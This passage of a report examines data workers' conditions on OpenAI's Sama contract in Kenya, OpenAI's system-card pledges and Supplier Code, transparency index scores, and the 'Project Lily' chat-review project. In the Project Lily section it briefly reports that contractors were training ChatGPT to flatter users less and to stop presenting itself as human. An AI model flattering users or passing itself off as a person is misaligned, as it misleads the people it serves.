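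Raising an agent's pay to the 54,000 shillings in the coastal benchmark would have cost about $1 more per hour, before any extra payroll costs. That is 8 percent of the contract rate, or around $16,000 over the hours that $200,000 could buy.

### Workload and counseling

Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70. Mophat Okinyi, one of the workers who later petitioned Kenya's parliament, said he viewed up to 700 passages a day (Rowe, 2023, *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*).

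| Account | Passages per shift | Time per passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sama | 70 | 7.7 minutes |
| Three employees, low end | 150 | 3.6 minutes |
| Three employees, high end | 250 | 2.2 minutes |
| Okinyi, maximum | 700 | 46 seconds |

These times include breaks. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. If the average was 500 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need eight hours and 20 minutes just to read 250 passages, leaving 40 minutes for choosing labels and taking breaks. At Sama's figure, reading would take less than two and a half hours. Okinyi was a quality analyst, so he may have been skimming passages that others had already labeled. That would explain most of the difference between his figure and the agents', but not the difference between the agents' figure and Sama's.

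All four employees said the work had scarred them mentally. They were entitled to see counselors but told Perrigo that the sessions did not help and were rare because of pressure to produce. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups.

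Both Sama's and the workers' accounts may be partly true, because workers can have a right to counseling and still be unable to use it. A written policy would prove the entitlement Sama described, but only a comparison of attendance records with production targets could show whether workers had time to go.

Later testimony supports the employees. Richard Mathenge, who led a team on the project, told TheWrap that the counselor seemed unqualified and asked questions such as "What is your name?" Okinyi described insomnia, panic attacks and depression, and said his wife had left him. The petitioners, who put the number of moderators on the OpenAI account at 51, say in *‘It’s destroyed me completely’* that they had too little warning about what they would have to read. In the documentary *Data Workers Organizing*, made for the Data Workers' Inquiry in 2024, Mathenge presents Okinyi and two other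 former Sama workers and calls for living wages and a role for unions.

These accounts come from named people, so they are easier to check than the anonymous ones, but they are not a random sample, since Mathenge and Okinyi both helped found a union. Their memories of pay also differ from the payslips. Mathenge put the pay at about $1 an hour and sometimes less, which is below Perrigo's lowest figure.

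### How the work ended

In February 2022, Sama began a pilot for a separate OpenAI project, collecting sexual and violent images. OpenAI paid $787.50 for the 1,400 images Sama delivered, or about 56 cents each. According to a billing document that Perrigo saw, some were in a category that OpenAI used for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to possess in the United States. Within weeks, Sama had canceled all its work for OpenAI.

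The companies disagree about what OpenAI asked for. Sama said the original agreement did not mention illegal content and that OpenAI added instructions about "some illegal categories" after work had begun. Sama's staff in East Africa raised concerns, and the company ended the pilot and gave notice on the other projects. OpenAI said it had never intended to collect material in the illegal category, called the episode a miscommunication, and said it had not opened the images in question. Neither company has published the additional instructions, which would probably settle the disagreement.

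Four employees told Perrigo that their managers gave another reason for ending the work, which was TIME's investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook. TIME published the investigation on February 14, and three days later Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Both explanations could be true, because a company already in trouble over disturbing content had good reason to drop a client that seemed to want more of it.

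Sama told the workers in late February that it did not want to expose them to such content again. They replied that the job was how they provided for their families. Most moved to other projects without the $70 monthly bonus, which had been 29 percent of an agent's pay before commission. Others lost their jobs. Sama delivered the last labels in March, eight months early.

Stopping the image work was right, but workers who had done nothing wrong bore much of the cost, and neither company appears to have planned for that. Replacing the lost bonus for 36 people over the remaining eight months would have cost about $20,000. OpenAI put the final value of the contracts at about $150,000, around $50,000 less than the original price. A contract can require the buyer to pay for a transition period and continued counseling if the work stops early, whichever side ends it. This also makes it easier for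 a vendor to refuse dangerous work, since it can do so without cutting its employees' pay.

The same problem recurred on a larger scale in April 2026, when Meta ended a contract and Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama had tried to keep the work. Vota argues that the development organizations that funded companies like Sama expected workers to move on to better jobs one at a time and never accounted for a client leaving all at once. One worker, Grace, who had spent more than a decade at Sama and earned 30,000 shillings a month before the layoffs, told Tech Policy Press that she would have to start from scratch.

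### OpenAI's argument that Sama was responsible

OpenAI told Perrigo that it had set no productivity targets, which may well be true. Former workers told CBS News that Sama pushed them to finish faster than its clients required. Sama denies this, but if the workers are right, the pressure came from Sama. OpenAI also said it had understood that workers' exposure to explicit content would be limited, but its statement gave no number for the limit. A buyer that wants such a limit has to write it into the contract and then check the daily counts, and OpenAI had more need to do so because it left the productivity targets to Sama.

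OpenAI also said that Sama managed pay and counseling. Sama did run the payroll, but OpenAI negotiated the contract price and could have made a minimum take-home wage a condition of payment. A low contract price is a weak explanation for the wages, since another dollar an hour would have made a large difference to workers. The larger failure seems to be that OpenAI bought labor at $12.50 an hour without securing any particular share for the workers. Margarida Silva, who wrote a report on these supply chains for the research group SOMO, told Tech Policy Press that big technology companies could use their power as buyers to ensure good conditions but don't appear to do so.

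OpenAI also believed that Sama offered one-to-one counseling, let people opt out of any work without penalty, and gave sensitive material only to specially trained workers. The claim about counseling is disputed. Opting out probably carried a penalty in practice, because workers who moved to other projects lost the bonus. Mathenge told TheWrap that he had been labeling images for self-driving cars before Sama transferred him to the OpenAI project, which is not much of a specialist background, though he may have received training afterward.

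A spokesperson told TheWrap that OpenAI had chosen Sama partly for its "commitment to good practices". Sama marketed itself as an ethical company, so the belief was understandable, but OpenAI could easily have tested it by asking for anonymized payslips and counseling records, or by speaking to a few agents without their managers. OpenAI said it later asked Sama about working conditions, and that Sama replied it was leaving content moderation. The spokesperson did not say when OpenAI asked. Sama announced that exit in January 2023, ten months after its last delivery, so the question may have come too late to help anyone on the project.

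Several of PAI's guidelines concern things that OpenAI controlled directly. It supplied the passages, so it could have run a pilot to see how long they took and how people coped with them. It could also have tested the labeling instructions. Workers had a way to send questions to its researchers. In March 2022 a Sama employee asked them how to label a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous, and the document that Perrigo saw recorded no answer. OpenAI could have let workers use the same route to report that they were not getting counseling.

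PAI issued the two-page version of its guidelines in 2022, after OpenAI had signed the contracts, so it would be unfair to hold OpenAI to their exact text. PAI published the DeepMind case study in November 2022, according to the references in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). But the idea that buyers had duties toward these workers was already available when OpenAI signed, since PAI's earlier paper, *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services*, dates from 2021, according to *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023). OpenAI was a PAI member by the time of the TIME investigation.

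Leaving everything to the vendor also assumes that the vendor will still exist when workers seek a remedy. In *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, Perrigo (November 2026) reported that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. Former workers who want compensation from Sama may now have to compete with its other creditors.

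## What OpenAI has promised since 2023, and what can be verified

In March 2023, two months after TIME published its investigation of the Sama contract, OpenAI released GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, which describes the model's risks and the steps OpenAI had taken to reduce them. Footnote 28 of the system card concerns the people who wrote and ranked answers to train the model.

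OpenAI wrote there that it followed "industry-best practices" with all workers. It said they could opt out of any task they found unpleasant, earned "a market wage commensurate with the work they deliver," and could discuss the work and raise objections. According to OpenAI, it used software to filter out sensitive content on ordinary projects. On sensitive projects, it said it relied on vendors' protections, such as mandatory breaks, blurred or gray images, and clear project categories so that the material would not surprise workers. OpenAI also said it had introduced wellness surveys for vendors' workers and regularly discussed support procedures with the vendors.

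OpenAI could have learned from surveys like these that workers in Nairobi found counseling hard to get, without relying on Sama's account. But the footnote includes no survey results or vendor names. OpenAI also wrote it in the present tense, a year after Sama's last delivery, so it isn't evidence of how OpenAI treated those workers.

### A market wage is not a living wage

The footnote cites two works as its source for best practice. According to the reference list in OpenAI's *GPT-4* system card, these are PAI's sourcing guidelines from November 2022 and its paper on responsible sourcing from June 2021.

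OpenAI promised market wages, but the PAI guidelines it cited require at least a living wage. The market wage can be lower than that, so OpenAI's promise protects workers least where labor is cheapest. If annotators in a city usually earn $3 an hour and the living wage there is $5, a vendor that pays $3 keeps OpenAI's promise but breaks PAI's guideline. For a doctor who checks medical answers, the market wage would be far above a living wage, so OpenAI's promise would guarantee more than PAI's guideline.

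Atkin and Schoar's experiment suggests that Sama was hardly paying below the local market, so its pay would probably have passed OpenAI's test. OpenAI could have made the same promise in 2021 and still signed the same contracts.

The phrase "commensurate with the work they deliver" might add something if OpenAI meant that harder or more valuable work should earn more, but it could equally justify paying slower workers less. OpenAI didn't explain the phrase. A market wage is practical because a buyer can look up what other employers pay and avoid the kind of argument Appen had with Fairwork over the benchmark. But that would be a reason to cite a standard other than PAI's, which is the one OpenAI cited.

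### Section 4.2 of the Supplier Code

OpenAI now has a much longer set of rules in its Supplier Code of Conduct, which it last updated on October 15, 2026. The code applies to every kind of supplier, including staffing agencies and data-center operators, and to their subcontractors. Section 4.2 deals with "human data services," a category that includes labeling, content moderation, ranking answers for RLHF, testing models for dangerous behavior, and reviewing users' prompts. The update date doesn't show when OpenAI introduced section 4.2 or which earlier projects, if any, it covered.

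Vendors must tell applicants during recruitment about psychologically unsafe work. The former Sama workers who petitioned Kenya's parliament in 2023 said they had too little warning. Vendors must also provide regular breaks, rotate tasks or limit exposure, and offer confidential mental health support "where needed." Productivity targets must be reasonable, transparent and consistent with safe work, and vendors may not use monitoring software to discourage breaks. The rule on monitoring software would matter a great deal at a vendor that tracks idle time as closely as Appen does.

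The code offers less than the footnote did in two respects. The footnote gave workers the right to refuse any task they found unpleasant, while the code lets them pause or decline tasks that are "psychologically unsafe" or outside the agreed work. A task can be unpleasant without being unsafe, and the code doesn't specify who decides what is unsafe. On pay, the code requires vendors to obey minimum-wage laws and provide "fair compensation," which it doesn't define. It doesn't mention a market wage or a living wage.

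This doesn't prove that OpenAI has lowered its standards, because the footnote described OpenAI's own practice with data workers, while the code sets minimum rules for all suppliers. OpenAI's contracts may require more, since the code adds to a vendor's contractual duties. But OpenAI doesn't publish the contracts, so the legal minimum is the only specific wage floor in the code that an outsider could hold a vendor to.

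The following table compares the code with PAI's guidelines and Fairwork's principles, including the changes Fairwork made in November 2025.

| Issue | PAI | Fairwork | OpenAI's Supplier Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | Living wage | Minimum wage for the first point, living wage for the second | Legal minimum, plus undefined "fair compensation" |
| Unpaid time | Pay covers instructions, training and checking | Also corrections and, on platforms, looking for tasks | No compulsory unpaid work, but no definition of work |
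| Distressing content | Reporting template covers support for workers | Safe work, and no secrecy agreement that stops workers from seeking help | Warning before hiring, breaks, exposure limits or rotation, support where needed, right to decline unsafe tasks |
| Job security | Not in the guidelines | Contracts that can last as long as the project, then secure employment | No minimum contract length |
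| Organizing | Not in the guidelines | Freedom to organize, then a recognized union, works council or role in governance | Freedom to organize and bargain, within local law |
| Complaints | A channel for questions, problems and rejected work | A right to appeal | Confidential channels, including for platform workers, and direct reports to OpenAI |
| Public disclosure | A template for the buyer's own report | Published vendor scores, but optional publication for certified buyers | None required |
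| Outside checks | None | Fairwork's researchers interview workers and examine documents | Audits if OpenAI asks for them |

The code has stronger provisions on organizing and distressing content than PAI's guidelines do. Where the law restricts unions, vendors must support another lawful form of representation. The code also extends complaint channels to workers whom companies easily overlook, including agency, subcontracted and platform workers.

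Its rule on unpaid time is harder to interpret. A vendor that requires annotators to attend unpaid training has presumably broken the rule. But a platform could argue that someone who refreshes a page for two hours, hoping for tasks, isn't working and hasn't been told to do it. Most of the US data workers AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed weren't paid for such waiting, so the definition of work could affect many people's earnings.

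The right to decline a task has a similar gap. Under the code, workers who use it must not lose "legally owed pay," but on a platform that pays by the task, a worker who declines one is owed nothing for it. A vendor could probably also, without breaking the code, withdraw a bonus like the one at Sama from a worker who opted out of explicit material. She would then lose a large part of her pay. To make refusal affordable, OpenAI would have to require vendors to keep paying the bonus for some time or to offer other work at the same rate.

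### What the code does not ask of OpenAI

PAI wrote its guidelines for the buyer, whereas OpenAI wrote its code for the vendors, which affects who has to act when a project goes wrong. The code does not require OpenAI to run a pilot, test its instructions or pay enough to cover the cost of meeting its requirements.

Rotation and exposure limits, for example, cost money. If a vendor lets annotators read violent passages for only four hours of an eight-hour shift, it has to find them other work for the rest or pay them to do nothing. A vendor that includes this cost in its bid may lose to one that doesn't. OpenAI could prevent that by requiring every bidder to list the cost of breaks and counseling separately, and by rejecting bids that leave them out.

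A code that adds duties without changing the price paid to vendors leaves in place the competitive pressure that Muldoon and colleagues described. A defender of the code could reply that vendors know their own costs and shouldn't sign contracts they can't carry out lawfully. That is a fair point about large vendors with many clients, but it is less convincing for a small vendor that depends on a single lead firm.

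The code also has no rule for when a project ends. A vendor that loses OpenAI's business can dismiss its workers as quickly as local law and their contracts allow. OpenAI doesn't promise notice, transition pay or continued counseling, all of which would have helped the workers in Nairobi in 2022.

### Audits and complaints

OpenAI has given itself considerable power to investigate its vendors. It can ask for records of every worker, including those hired through agencies, with contract terms, start and end dates, and any fees paid to or by them. Vendors must identify relevant subcontractors on request, monitor whether they comply, and take part in audits by OpenAI or its agents. OpenAI needed such records to check its beliefs about Sama. These rights would make it harder for OpenAI to claim ignorance in a future dispute.

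The code sets no schedule for audits and doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing anything. It also doesn't require auditors to interview workers away from their managers, which matters because documents can make working conditions look much better than they are.

If a vendor breaks the rules, it has to address the harm and work with OpenAI on a remedy within an agreed period. For "material or persistent" violations, OpenAI "may take appropriate action," but the code sets no fixed penalty. Some flexibility is sensible, because canceling a contract over low wages could leave the underpaid workers with no wages. Back pay would be a better remedy, and the code's general duty to address harm could include it, but only the section on child labor and forced labor specifically puts the affected person first.

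Workers can also report problems to OpenAI anonymously through a website, and vendors are not allowed to stop them. In principle this gives workers the way to contact the client that Miceli and Posada found missing, but it works only if they know that the website exists and that OpenAI is the client. In its *supplier security measures*, OpenAI instructs vendors to give the code to "all relevant personnel" and have them formally acknowledge it. If "relevant" includes annotators, each of them should at least have seen the website's address, but a vendor might decide that it means only managers and security staff.

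The code protects people who report concerns to OpenAI, to a government authority or through another "legally protected" channel, so a worker who talks to a journalist may not be covered. It also doesn't specify whether a secrecy agreement can stop a worker from describing the work to her own therapist. Secrecy also affects what can be verified, because the public learned about the Sama contract through leaks.

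OpenAI could make the system easier to check without naming a vendor by publishing how many audits it carried out each year, how many workers the auditors interviewed, how many complaints it received, and how many of those complaints ended in back pay. Outsiders still couldn't confirm the figures, but they could see whether anyone was using the rules.

### Transparency scores

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added new indicators and companies, which may account for some of the drop. Stanford University (2025) reports that OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to second-to-last in 2025 among the six companies scored every year.

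Three indicators directly concerning data workers measure whether a developer discloses its five largest sources of new human-made data, the instructions it gives them, and the workers' pay, location and protections. In the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, OpenAI scored zero on all three for its model o3. Each entry reads "Not disclosed." OpenAI said that some of the training data came from "human trainers," but did not say who employed them.

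These zeros are unlikely to be an oversight by the researchers, because OpenAI had an opportunity to supply the information. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI among the seven companies that submitted their own reports. OpenAI could have earned the point on pay and conditions even by saying that it didn't know what they were.

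A company could earn the point on this indicator without treating its workers well. The index's example of a qualifying answer is an imaginary vendor that pays workers in Kenya 15,000 shillings a month. That is less than the basic salary of 21,000 shillings for agents on OpenAI's project at Sama, and those wages brought OpenAI a lot of criticism. Disclosure still lets other people compare the wage with a benchmark, which they can't do while the entry is "Not disclosed."

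Anthropic, a rival AI company, also scored zero on all three indicators, although Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* contains more about its data workers. In the system card for its Claude 4 models, Anthropic said it would work only with platforms that shared its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" and safe workplaces. Its standard services agreement required crowd-work vendors to meet minimum expectations for workers' wellbeing. Stanford's reviewers credited Anthropic with "significant information" on protections but found nothing on pay. Anthropic repeated the commitment in the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to an automated summary in ConductAtlas' *Crowd Worker Welfare and Procurement Standards*.

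"Fair and ethical" is no more precise than "market wage," so neither company gave outsiders a pay figure they could check. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI on protections in the 2025 index. Section 4.2 has probably narrowed the gap, but it wouldn't earn OpenAI the missing point, because the indicator also requires companies to disclose actual pay and the main countries where people work.

Certification could supply some of the missing evidence, but in November 2026 Fairwork's certification website did not list OpenAI as certified. OpenAI may have had a confidential audit, which would not appear there.

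### Project Lily

The public has learned more about at least one of OpenAI's recent projects from leaks than from the company. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Internal documents he saw show the contractors training the chatbot to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. It shouldn't, for example, begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to," according to Tech Times UK's summary of 404 Media's reporting, *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026).

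The pay was more than $50 an hour, for work that one reviewer called "very rote." That is four times the hourly rate in the Sama contracts, a rate that also had to cover the vendor's own costs. The comparison is rough because the projects were five years apart and involved different tasks. Still, it shows that OpenAI's data workers are not always badly paid, since $50 an hour would exceed a living wage in most of the world.

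Monthly earnings depend on hours as well as the hourly rate. A reviewer who gets 12 hours of work a week at $50 makes $600, the same as someone who works 40 hours at $15. To compare the jobs properly, one would need to know how many hours Lily's reviewers get, how long their contracts last, and whether they are paid for training and waiting. One well-paid project is also weak evidence of what OpenAI's vendors pay elsewhere.

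The same reviewer complained that the instructions kept changing and often contradicted one another. AWU-CWA and TechEquity list unclear evaluation criteria among the problems of US data workers generally. Workers can lose money or even their jobs if a checker applies a new rule to an answer they rated under an old one. OpenAI's code requires vendors to set transparent quality standards, but that helps little if the client keeps changing its instructions.

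Reviewers may also encounter distressing conversations. Cox points out that people use ChatGPT as a therapist and tell it intimate things. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, explains that OpenAI first uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information, but removing a name doesn't make a message about abuse easier to read. Section 4.2 covers prompt review, so vendors on such a project would have to assess this risk and offer support where needed. The code is less clear about anyone OpenAI hires directly, because it describes what suppliers owe their workers and a freelancer might count as a supplier.

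Most of the public argument about Lily has concerned users. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it had told users that people might read their chats. Constantin reports that OpenAI didn't answer before publication and afterward pointed to a help page. In September 2026, two users filed a proposed class action. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* summarizes their claim that OpenAI let outside companies review conversations without consent.

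This is a privacy case and makes no claim about wages or working conditions, but it could still affect data workers. If the court eventually orders OpenAI to hand over documents, they may include its agreements with the reviewing companies. OpenAI might also respond to the embarrassment by tightening its secrecy agreements, which would make it harder for reviewers to tell anyone how they are treated.
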